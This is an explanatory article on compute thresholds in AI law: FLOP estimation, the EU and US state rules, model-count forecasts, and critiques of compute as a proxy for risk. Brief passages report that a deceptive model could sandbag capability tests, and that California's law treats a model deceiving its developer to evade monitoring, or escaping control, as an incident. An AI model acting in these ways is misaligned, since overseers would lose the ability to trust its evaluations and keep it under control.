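# Training-compute thresholds: whether they measure AI risk and how spending compute on data can evade them

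## Training-compute thresholds and the laws that use them

A training-compute threshold is an amount of computation that a law or policy uses to classify artificial intelligence models. Developers who use more than that amount to train a model have additional duties, such as notifying a regulator, testing the model for dangerous abilities or publishing a safety plan. The European Union included a threshold in its AI Act of 2024, and California, New York and Illinois adopted their own in 2025 and 2026. The US federal government had one from October 2023 to January 2025.

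Lawmakers based thresholds on training compute because little else can be measured early enough. They wanted to cover the few general-purpose models capable of serious harm, but nobody can test the abilities of a model that does not exist yet. A company about to train one does know roughly how much compute it will use, and models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. Critics now question that link for two reasons. Better methods let developers reach a given ability with less compute every year. Developers can also use large amounts of compute to produce or improve training text, and some of the rules leave that compute out of the total.

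### What the number counts

Training-compute thresholds are measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. The threshold in the EU's law is 10^25, a 1 followed by 25 zeros, and the American threshold is ten times that, 10^26. American lawmakers wrote "integer or floating-point operations", so whole-number arithmetic counts too.

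FLOP, a total count of operations, is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, the speed that chip makers advertise. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in the George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, compares the compute used to train a model to the distance a car has travelled. In that comparison, FLOP per second is the car's speed.

A language model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it turns a stretch of text into a prediction of the next token (a word or a fragment of one). Before training, the numbers are random and the predictions are useless. In pre-training, the developer runs trillions of tokens of text through the model in batches, and the computers make two passes for each batch. In the forward pass, they use the parameters to compute predictions from the text. In the backward pass, they compare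 those predictions with the actual next tokens and work out how much each parameter contributed to the error. They then adjust every parameter slightly to reduce the error.

A pre-trained model can continue almost any text, but it will not dependably answer a question or follow an instruction. Developers teach it to do so in post-training, by fine-tuning it on examples of good answers and by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and training strengthens whatever scored well. This stage used to take very little compute. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study by Erben, Negele and colleagues for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, looked at Tülu 405B, which was built from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. One step of its post-training, in which the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers, took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, and pre-training had taken some 80,000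 times as much. That ratio applies to only one recipe, though. Developers of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, can use far more compute on reinforcement learning. At the time of the study, only the Chinese company DeepSeek had published much detail about how it did so.

Running the finished model to produce output is called inference. The parameters no longer change, so the computers do only the forward pass.

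### Two ways to estimate the total

Developers rarely publish their training compute, and when they do they seldom explain how they arrived at it. Erben and colleagues set out the two usual methods of estimating it. One starts from the machines:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × training time

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that they achieve in practice. Developers typically get between 20 and 60 per cent, because the chips spend much of a run waiting for data to arrive from memory or for an earlier step to finish. Halving the precision with which a chip stores each number roughly doubles its peak speed, so an estimate of training compute has to use the peak for the number format that the developer trained in.

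Nvidia's H100, the chip behind many large training runs of 2024, peaks at close to 10^15 FLOP per second in the usual 16-bit format. In July 2024 xAI became the first company to put 100,000 of them into one cluster. At 40 per cent utilisation, that cluster does 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second. It would pass the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about three days and the American threshold of 10^26 in about 29 days, while large training runs usually last two to four months.

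The other method ignores the machines and starts from the model. For each token, the forward pass costs about two FLOP per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass costs about twice as much, four FLOP per parameter. Together they make six:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which the company released in July 2024, shows how this works. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

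6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The formula leaves out some computation, chiefly in attention, which relates each token to earlier ones and needs more computation as the text gets longer. Erben and colleagues included this work and got 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, so the formula's estimate is about 6 per cent low. The hardware method is also consistent with the estimate. At 40 per cent utilisation, Meta's 16,384 H100 chips would need about 67 days to do 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, well within the normal length of a training run.

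Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters, so only those active parameters belong in the formula. A model with a trillion parameters that uses a tenth of them per token takes about as much compute per training token as an ordinary model with 100 billion.

A developer can use the parameter formula before training starts, because it has already chosen the model's size and the amount of data. Outsiders usually cannot, because companies keep both numbers secret. Hardware figures are less sensitive, they work for any training technique, and a cloud provider could roughly check them against its own records. For these reasons, Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method for regulators. However, it counts all the compute on the same chips together, so it cannot separate one technique's compute from another's if a law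 treats them differently.

Even when part of the input is a guess, the two methods seldom disagree by more than a factor of two. A difference of that size doesn't matter for a model at 10^24 FLOP, but a model that outsiders estimate at 7 × 10^25 could be on either side of the American threshold.

By the same arithmetic, a 1,000-token answer from Llama 3.1 405B takes about 8 × 10^14 FLOP, less than one second of a single H100 at its peak. About 47 billion such answers would use as much compute as training the model did. A service that gave a billion of them a day would reach that total in under seven weeks, and over a popular model's lifetime, inference can use many times as much compute as training. None of the laws counts the compute that customers use for inference.

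### The federal order and the European act

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, set the first compute threshold to take effect anywhere. A company that trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP had to tell the federal government about the training, how it protected the model's weights from theft, and the results of its safety tests. The order set a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. Those models are far smaller than language models, and the fear was that they could help someone design a pathogen.

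No model on the market had crossed 10^26 operations when President Biden signed his executive order, as the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) points out. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the first model to cross the threshold, xAI's Grok 3, came out the following month.

The EU's main threshold is lower. Regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and that it therefore poses a systemic risk. The company that puts the model on the market, which the act calls the provider, must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. A provider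 can contest the presumption by showing that its model is weaker than the leading ones.

In guidelines of July 2025, the Commission gave a second, lower figure, 10^23 FLOP of training compute, as an indication that a model is general-purpose, provided it can generate language, images or video. Providers of general-purpose models have lighter duties, which are to keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Llama 3.1 405B took about 380 times the compute of the lower EU threshold and nearly four times that of the upper one, but well under half of the American figure. The provider of a model trained with that much compute therefore has the EU's strictest duties for general-purpose models but none under the state laws.

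The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus but left the compute threshold unchanged. In November 2025, the lobby group CCIA, whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, had complained that the proposal kept the "outdated compute threshold" (Euronews, 2025). The final text took effect on 27 July 2026, and a month later the Center for Data Innovation still gave the threshold as 10^25. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an unofficial guide, lists eleven changes, none of which concerns the threshold. The Commission can raise or lower it by a delegated act, a secondary measure that does not need a new law.

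The AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models, can now demand information, run its own evaluations, order remedies and impose fines. It can also charge a company up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover for each day a breach continues.

### Three state laws

California's legislature passed its first attempt, Senate Bill 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. Its successor became law on 29 September 2025. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model (one that learns from broad data and adapts to many tasks) trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The threshold is a fixed cutoff, with no presumption for developers to contest. The law applies to a developer as soon as it begins a training run that it intends to take past that figure.

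California legislators defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user. The law uses its FLOP figure only to determine whose models the state will look at, not to define catastrophic risk.

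Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a frontier model, covering basics such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert an authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. Critical safety incidents include deaths or injuries after a loss of control. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test meant to provoke it and clearly raises catastrophic risk.

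Large frontier developers, defined as those whose gross revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year, have additional duties. They must write, publish and follow a framework that describes how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, how they secure unreleased model weights, and when they use outside assessors. They must also summarise their risk assessments in their transparency reports and send the state regular summaries, by default every three months, of the risks from using their models inside the company. The revenue test matters only for developers that cross the 10^26 FLOP threshold, so a low-revenue start-up above the threshold has only the basic duties, and a company below it has none, however large its revenue.

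New York amended its law to nearly match California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended one on 27 March 2026. According to the Center for Data Innovation, the first version included a floor of $100 million in compute costs and covered distilled models, which developers train to imitate the output of a stronger model. The amendment replaced both provisions with California's wording. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, it also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth, leaving them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

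New York's law still differs from California's in some ways. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a frontier developer has 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. A large frontier developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement naming its owners and contacts and paid its share of the regulator's costs. Accredited universities in the state are exempt when they do academic research.

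In July 2026, Illinois became the third state with such a law. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue. It also has New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents and requires a similar disclosure statement. From 2028, each large frontier developer must also hire an independent third party, with no financial interest in the company, to audit its compliance every year. The developer must then publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls this the first such requirement in the country. In the other two states, a large developer need only describe how it uses outside assessors.

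The three laws favor disclosure over permission. John Bailey, who compares them in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, defends this as the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules. No state bans a model for its size or makes a developer wait for approval of its safety case. A developer that crosses the 10^26 threshold must complete paperwork, some of it demanding, and faces possible penalties that are small compared with the cost of a frontier training run.

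After the Omnibus and the Illinois act, the lines stood as follows.

| Rule | Line (FLOP) | What follows above the line | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Developer reports training, weight security and test results to the federal government | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14110, biological-sequence models | 10^23 | Same reports | Ended with the rest of the order |
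| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23 (an indication only) | Documentation, copyright policy, public summary of training content | Duties apply since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 (a presumption the provider can contest) | Notice to the Commission, evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports, security | Duties apply since August 2025; the Omnibus left the figure alone |
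| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Transparency report; incident report in 15 days. Above $500 million revenue: published safety framework and regular risk summaries | In effect since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | As in California, but incident report in 72 hours. Above $500 million revenue: also a disclosure statement every two years | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | As in New York, with the disclosure statement every year. Above $500 million revenue: also an annual independent audit | Disclosure from January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 |

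The states have also scheduled reviews of their definitions. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definition of "frontier model". The law, archived in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), requires the department to consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify that. Only the legislature can change the compute threshold. New York's regulator will start publishing reports with suggested amendments in 2028, and the Illinois agency will do so in 2029.

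On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of a "Great American AI Act", which the GW Regulatory Studies Center describes as an attempt to make the three states' regime federal. The draft keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations. No model exceeded that threshold in 2023, but the Center for Data Innovation cites projections by the research group Epoch AI that about 30 notable models will exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

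## The case for compute as a first filter

Much of the later support for compute thresholds builds on *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (2024), by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. They concede that training compute is a very crude proxy for risk. But a regulator has to decide early which few models to examine closely, and they think no other measure works as well for that.

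### Why training compute

The argument starts from scaling laws, which researchers found by training many models of different sizes. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token, and it falls in a regular way as training compute rises. Models with lower loss also tend to do better at practical tasks. A more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it or if it pursues goals its developer did not intend. People also rely on it more, so its mistakes matter more.

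Each of these links is loose, as Heim and Koessler admit. On some tasks, larger models did worse than smaller ones, at least until developers scaled them up further. An ability can also seem to appear suddenly when the loss has fallen only slightly. And the harm a capable model does depends partly on outside factors, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can withstand an attack. Erben and colleagues add that compute gives some indication of a model's average performance over many tasks but does not reliably predict its performance on any single one. This unreliability would be a serious flaw in a rule that used compute to decide whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, but it matters less if the rule only decides which models to test for that ability.

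Developers can estimate training compute before a run begins, which is earlier than anyone can test the model's abilities. A regulator who learns of a run in advance can require protection against theft before there are valuable weights to steal. Cloud companies can also help check the compute figure without seeing their customers' trade secrets.

Heim and Koessler also consider compute hard to game. If a law relied on test scores, a company could choose convenient tests or train its model to do badly on them while keeping the underlying abilities. To get under a compute threshold, the company has to use less compute, which produces a weaker model if the architecture and training method stay the same. A weaker model is generally less dangerous too, so the company gains little by avoiding the rule.

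The case for compute as a first filter depends heavily on the training method staying the same. Heim and Koessler treat better methods as ordinary progress that regulators can handle by revising the threshold. Their argument is weaker for a developer that uses compute to improve its training data. They would count only pre-training compute, partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1 per cent to that at the time. They also acknowledge that training compute indicates how much data a developer used but not how good the data was.

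Training compute also tracks spending. Heim and Koessler estimated that renting the chips for a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $7 million, and a run of 10^26 about $70 million. They called their assumed rent of $1.80 an hour for an H100 optimistic, and they left out staff and experiments. At 40 per cent utilisation, the same rent gives about $12.5 million and $125 million. On either estimate, most university groups and small start-ups were well below the American threshold in 2024 and had no obligations under it. The news publication Transformer made this its main argument in *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published that autumn after California's governor had questioned such thresholds. It called them the best available tool for reducing the burden of AI regulation. The protection for small developers weakens over time, however, because the computation a dollar buys doubles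 roughly every two years.

### What the filter should decide

Heim and Koessler's main principle is that cruder measures should trigger lighter legal duties. Compute can justify requiring a company to notify the regulator, test its model and assess the risks, but not permanently restricting the model, because compute is too poor a guide to what the model can do. For those restrictions they want a second threshold based on the test results, so that only companies whose models turned out to have a dangerous ability would have to add safeguards.

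They make an exception for precautions that cannot wait, chiefly protecting the weights from theft. Developers should take these as soon as they cross the compute threshold, but the regulator should let a developer drop them if the tests show that its model is harmless.

Regulators in other fields already use simple thresholds to decide what to examine closely. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level, and carries out a more expensive study only if it does. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the systemic risks they pose. A platform that large may be harmless, but its size is a reason to require the assessment.

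Heim and Koessler think most AI rules should not depend on compute. Discrimination in hiring comes largely from how an employer uses a model, and a model of any size can infringe copyright.

Heim and Koessler judged that, by these standards, President Biden's executive order and the EU's AI Act both used compute mostly as they should. The order mainly required reports. The act allows for mistakes in both directions, since a provider can contest the presumption that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk, and the European Commission can classify a model below that threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds, including the number of businesses that use it. California's fixed cutoff has neither correction, but the duties it triggers are mostly disclosure, which Heim and Koessler think a crude measure can support.

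### How compute compares with other measures

Heim and Koessler rated eleven possible measures on seven features, in what they call a first-pass ranking. The table gives their ratings for six of them on the features that matter most for a filter. Effective compute, one of the six, is the compute a developer would have needed to reach the same performance with older methods. Risk estimates are direct estimates of how likely and how severe the harm from a model would be.

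| Measure | Correlation with risk | Ease of measurement | Difficulty of gaming | Available before training | Ease of outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes | High |
| Number of parameters | Low to medium | High | Medium | Yes | High |
| Capability tests | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | No | Medium |
| Effective compute | Medium to high | Medium | Medium | No | Medium |
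| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | High | No | Medium |
| Risk estimates | High | Low | Medium | Yes | Medium |

Training compute gets only a medium rating on its correlation with risk, the feature that matters most. It still does well as a first filter because the measures that track risk more closely are harder to obtain or arrive too late. Risk estimates, for example, have little history to draw on and depend on the judgement of experts, who may miss an important way for things to go wrong.

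Capability tests cannot easily prove that a model is unable to do something, and a small change in a question's wording can change the result. Companies might also deliberately make a model underperform, or a deceptive model might do so by itself, which researchers call sandbagging. These ratings may be out of date, since they were made in 2024, when the first paper on testing for dangerous abilities was about a year old. But improved tests still cannot be run until training has begun, because there is no model to test.

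Heim and Koessler see more promise in effective compute because it accounts for better methods. They think it could become a single agreed measure of AI performance, comparable to GDP per capita. But researchers have not agreed on which kind of performance to use or at what stage to measure it, and calculating effective compute requires information that companies keep secret. For now, Heim and Koessler recommend that companies use it internally and advise regulators against using it.

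### Where the threshold belongs

People who accept all of this can still disagree about where to set the threshold, because it can serve two purposes. If it is meant to catch the most advanced models of the day, it has to rise, since developers use four to five times as much compute on their largest models each year. But better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of ability, so a threshold meant to catch every model at that level has to fall.

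Heim and Koessler do not choose a single number. In mid-2024 they described 10^26 as a threshold for models beyond any then available, whose abilities nobody had yet seen. A threshold of 10^25 covered the leading models of the time, such as GPT-4, and 10^24 would have been a very cautious choice that burdened many developers of harmless models. They expected a precautionary threshold to rise as regulators learned which models were safe, and thought it could also rise if society became better at defending itself.

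Erben and colleagues, who include Heim, would raise the EU threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP because the lower figure catches too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They want the threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, few enough for the regulator to examine properly. The regulator would review the threshold twice a year, allowing for the largest training runs to roughly double before the next review. It would also publish the range it expected for later thresholds, so that a company planning a run of several months would not be covered unexpectedly.

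Under this plan, the threshold would keep rising even as smaller models gained abilities that once existed only at the frontier. Erben and colleagues accept this and would deal with those abilities mainly through other rules. They would lower the threshold only as a last resort, because a lower one would also cover many old models.

They name two developments that could defeat the plan. First, developers might keep improving an old pre-trained model with post-training that uses little compute, so its compute total would hardly change. That would make compute useless as a basis for regulation, but in 2025 they saw no sign of it. They worried more about the second, that better methods could start to reduce the need for compute faster than developers were increasing their spending on it.

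A law can also make the threshold update automatically by tying it to the largest training run so far, for instance by covering every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute. Erben and colleagues see several drawbacks. Developers could not be sure in advance whether the law would cover their models, a leading company could shift the threshold by choosing what to disclose about its own runs, and the rule would not account for better methods. One exceptionally large training run could also release every competitor from its duties overnight, although their models would be no safer than before. Erben and colleagues lean towards a permanent expert body that monitors the field and adjusts the number.

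### How many models each threshold would catch

Where the threshold is set determines how much work the regulator has. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models each kind of threshold would capture through the end of 2028.

They began with the world's total computing for AI, which they expected to grow about 4.1 times a year. That figure averages a detailed forecast of 3.4 times and a historical rate of 6.3 times, weighted three to one in favour of the forecast. They then assumed that developers would use 40 per cent of the total to train models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent for models released in 2027 and 2028.

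Kumar and Manning then divided the training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions of 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the year's largest used about 90 per cent of all training compute. They also varied the largest model's share of each year's training compute, mostly between 5 and 50 per cent. They ran the simulation 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities. The table shows the median, with the range that contained 90 per cent of the results in brackets.

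| Threshold | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP, total by end of year | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP, total by end of year | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run, new models that year | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

The first two rows include every model released so far, while the last includes only one year's new models, which explains part of the contrast. Even so, the medians imply that about 48 new models would cross 10^25 in 2028 and about 34 would cross 10^26, compared with 15 for the moving threshold.

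The forecast's median count was 23 models above 10^25 at the end of 2024, 24 above 10^26 at the end of 2026 and 27 above 10^27 at the end of 2028. A regulator that wanted to keep about 25 models above its threshold would therefore have to raise it tenfold every two years. Raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 only once would delay the growth in the number of models above it by about two years.

Kumar and Manning tested their method on the years 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell inside their 90 per cent range. They had fitted the model to data from those same years, so this is weaker evidence than a test on new data would be. The medians could also be far from the actual counts. In 2021, 19 new models were within a factor of ten of the largest, but the method's median was 9.

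Their data came from Epoch AI's database of notable models, which leaves out many less prominent ones, so the medians are probably too low. But the totals also include models that European and US laws would not cover because their developers never offer them there. Other forecasts are much less certain. Erben and colleagues' projections of the number of models above 10^25 between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007.

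### Anthropic's proposal and the objection from Sacks

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has argued since June 2026 for the lower figure. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a set of proposals mainly for the US federal government, would place obligations only on developers whose models take more than 10^25 FLOP to train. Those developers would also have to either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

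These developers would have to test their models for risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research that could make any of these worse. They would publish the results and give independent evaluators access to their models. A government agency would review the conditions at least once a year. Anthropic also suggests that lawmakers may later need a threshold based on models' abilities, if the compute needed to train a dangerous model falls.

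In October 2026, Anthropic's representatives showed members of Congress a draft bill that a spokesperson said represented the framework, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Within days, David Sacks, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, attacked the bill, writing that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

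Sacks repeated the objection on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for federal legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports him saying that the proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP is about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP that leading models now use. He argued that small companies and independent developers would have to pay for safeguards designed for much more advanced systems, while the largest companies could absorb those costs more easily and gain an advantage over smaller competitors.

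But Anthropic's second condition exempts small developers. A start-up with modest revenue and spending would have no duties under the framework, however much compute it used. In this respect the framework is more lenient than California's law, under which a low-revenue company that crosses 10^26 still has the basic duties. The draft bill presumably has a similar size test, because Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, described it as a translation of the framework into legislative language. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes his statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

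This answers Sacks's objection for independent developers and most small companies, but less well for a heavily funded start-up, which could spend $1 billion a year on research long before it had much revenue. It also gives up one of Heim and Koessler's original arguments for compute, that the threshold alone would single out the richest developers. A run of 10^25 FLOP costs around $10 million in rented chips, so a law needs a separate test of company size to single them out.

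Sacks is right that 10^25 is now far below the frontier in compute, but whether it is the wrong threshold depends on its purpose. Erben and colleagues want to catch the most advanced models, and 10^25 was already too low for that in 2025. Anthropic bases its figure on how much training it thinks a potentially dangerous model needs. That amount does not rise when other companies train larger models, and it falls if methods keep improving.

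## The case that compute is the wrong measure

Raising or lowering a threshold only helps if compute is the right quantity to measure. Several critics argue that it isn't, for different reasons. A regulator could address some of their objections by changing the threshold or how compute is counted, but others would require a different kind of rule.

### An unstable link between compute and risk

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, wrote one of the most detailed critiques, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. With cleaner data, a developer can get the same performance from a shorter training run. Distillation, step-by-step reasoning and access to a search engine can make a model more capable while adding little to its training compute.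 A new architecture can change the relationship completely, and a threshold that lawmakers chose for the old architecture would then mean very little.

Some of Hooker's evidence comes from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models whose weights anyone can download. In about two years, the best scores there for models with at most 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 to 77 per cent. Falcon 180B did much worse than Llama 3 8B, which has less than a twentieth as many parameters. These comparisons show that size is a poor way to rank ordinary models. But training compute also depends on the amount of training text, so a small model can use more compute than its size suggests. The comparisons are also weaker evidence about the most capable language models, since neither Falcon 180B nor Llama 3 8B was at the frontier. Transformer pointed out a few months later that the most capable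 language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute.

Hooker also thinks that any fixed compute threshold will become outdated. Fixed thresholds suit quantities that barely change from year to year. Doctors can use the same birth weight for decades to decide which babies need extra care, because babies' weights follow a stable bell curve. But a few models use vastly more training compute than the rest, and the whole distribution shifts every year.

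She would replace the fixed figure with a relative one, as the EU does when it sets its poverty line at 60 per cent of median income. Regulators would rank each year's models on an index that combined compute with other measures, such as tests for the risks that concerned them most, and examine the top 5 to 10 per cent. They could group the models by type to avoid comparing a biology model with a chatbot.

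This would give regulators current models to examine every year, however the technology changed. But it would share some of the drawbacks that Erben and colleagues see in thresholds tied to the largest training run, such as leaving developers unsure whether the law will cover them. The number of models to examine would also depend on which ones the regulator ranked, since 5 per cent of the thousands that people share online could be hundreds.

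Hooker's other main objection is that nobody knows where to put the threshold. To choose 10^26 FLOP over some other number, lawmakers would need to know roughly how much compute produces a dangerous ability, but scaling laws reliably predict only a model's loss. Researchers have found that code-writing improves fairly steadily over a ten-billion-fold range of compute, but other abilities improve erratically, and the scaling curves are often based on fewer than 100 models. Hooker points out that none of the governments that had adopted 10^25 or 10^26 had justified its choice.

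Defenders of thresholds can reply that a first filter only has to be above the models that people already know to be safe, so that regulators look closely at anything larger. It doesn't need to mark the point where danger begins. But this reply only works if new abilities come mainly from using more compute than anyone has used before.

### Rules written for pre-training

Caputo (2025) questions that assumption in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*. Governments adopted compute thresholds while companies were improving their models mainly by scaling up pre-training. At that time, scaling laws gave regulators a rough idea of what the next training run would produce. In early 2025, Caputo saw increasing evidence that this period was ending, and argues that rules that depend on it will have serious problems if it does.

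The largest training runs have kept growing, but developers now use much more of their compute for reinforcement learning. The three state laws count that compute, so they still cover these models. The regulators' forecast has become less reliable, though, because the scaling laws for pre-training do not predict how much ability a given amount of reinforcement learning will add.

Caputo suggests that governments could instead require more transparency, consider training data, count total or inference compute, and build regulators' expertise. Counting inference would give up the early warning that makes training compute useful, because nobody knows before release how much customers will use a model.

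### Three faults in the FLOP total

Writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind's policy newsletter made a more technical case in a joint 2025 article. They identified three faults in the usual method of adding up the FLOP of pre-training and post-training.

Some FLOP add more ability than others. Once a model has a strong pre-trained base, a developer can improve it far more by using a little compute for reinforcement learning on reasoning problems than by using the same amount for extra pre-training. Two models with the same total training compute can therefore have very different abilities.

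This is harder to correct for than ordinary progress in methods. If the only change were more efficient pre-training, a regulator could update the threshold from time to time. No single adjustment works when several kinds of training add ability at different rates and affect one another. A regulator could in principle weight each kind of FLOP separately, but researchers don't yet understand the rates well enough to set the weights.

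Another fault is that the total leaves out some of the compute developers use, including compute for training the teacher model for distillation, generating synthetic data, and building reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. A developer may generate millions of answers to train a single reward model. Regulators can address this fault more directly than the others, by including these uses in the total.

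The remaining fault is that a model's abilities after release also depend on its tools and inference compute. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, makes a Claude model much better at programming by connecting it to other software. Counting training compute more carefully would not fix this, because the training is the same with or without the tools.

These writers do not conclude that governments should abandon compute. Like Heim and Koessler, they value it as an early, checkable way to select models for examination, and they expect the most advanced abilities to keep coming from the developers that spend the most on compute. They worry that the compute regulators count will become so small a share of what matters that the total no longer identifies the frontier models.

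### Incentives and definitions

Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues against using compute as the basis for any lasting law. In *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, from the spring of 2024, he compares AI rules with American banking law, which regulates banks differently according to the capital they hold. Banks generally want to grow, so they accept moving into a stricter class, but compute is a cost that developers want to reduce even without a legal reason.

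Ball thinks this leaves regulators with two bad choices. If they keep raising the threshold, it covers only the largest companies, which he believes already take safety seriously, while smaller ones soon build equally capable models with less compute. If they leave it unchanged, it eventually covers much of the industry. He would instead adapt existing law to AI and have government agencies develop voluntary technical standards and good practice for safety testing.

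The largest developers have used the savings from better methods to train larger and more capable models, not only to cut costs. The state laws also give them little reason to stay below 10^26 FLOP, since complying costs little compared with a run of that size. Ball's argument applies better to companies that want to match the leaders' abilities cheaply.

In *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, from later that year, Ball calls thresholds a reasonable way to get a few leading companies to talk to the government about their plans. But he argues that they will not last, partly because developers are learning to train one model across several data centres, which makes the full size of a run harder for outsiders to see.

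Ball made a more legal argument with Ketan Ramakrishnan in the Carnegie Endowment paper *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They have no objection to proxies as such, which the law uses all the time. They think this particular proxy is becoming too hard to define, and give several examples:

- When a training run fails and the developer restarts it from an earlier point, does the repeated work count twice?
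- Does a failed experiment count if it adds compute to a model but no ability?
- If a model keeps learning after release, does all the compute that customers use become training compute?
- If a model above the threshold helps to discover a much more efficient design, does the law cover a smaller model built on that design?

Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that lawmakers could answer all of these questions, but doubt they could do it clearly enough while training methods change so fast. States might also give different answers, so a model could fall under one state's law but not another's. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found that US states and foreign governments already disagree on key definitions and scope.

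Restarts and failed experiments matter mainly for models near the threshold, and a regulator could settle how to count them with a short guideline. Continual learning is a more serious problem because there is no obvious point at which to stop counting. Even a perfect count of compute would leave out where the more efficient design came from.

### The veto of SB 1047

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, raised several of these doubts when he vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and a late amendment added a minimum of $100 million in compute costs. It would have required developers to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or damage above $500 million. The attorney general could have sued developers for damages if they failed to meet these requirements and such harm followed.

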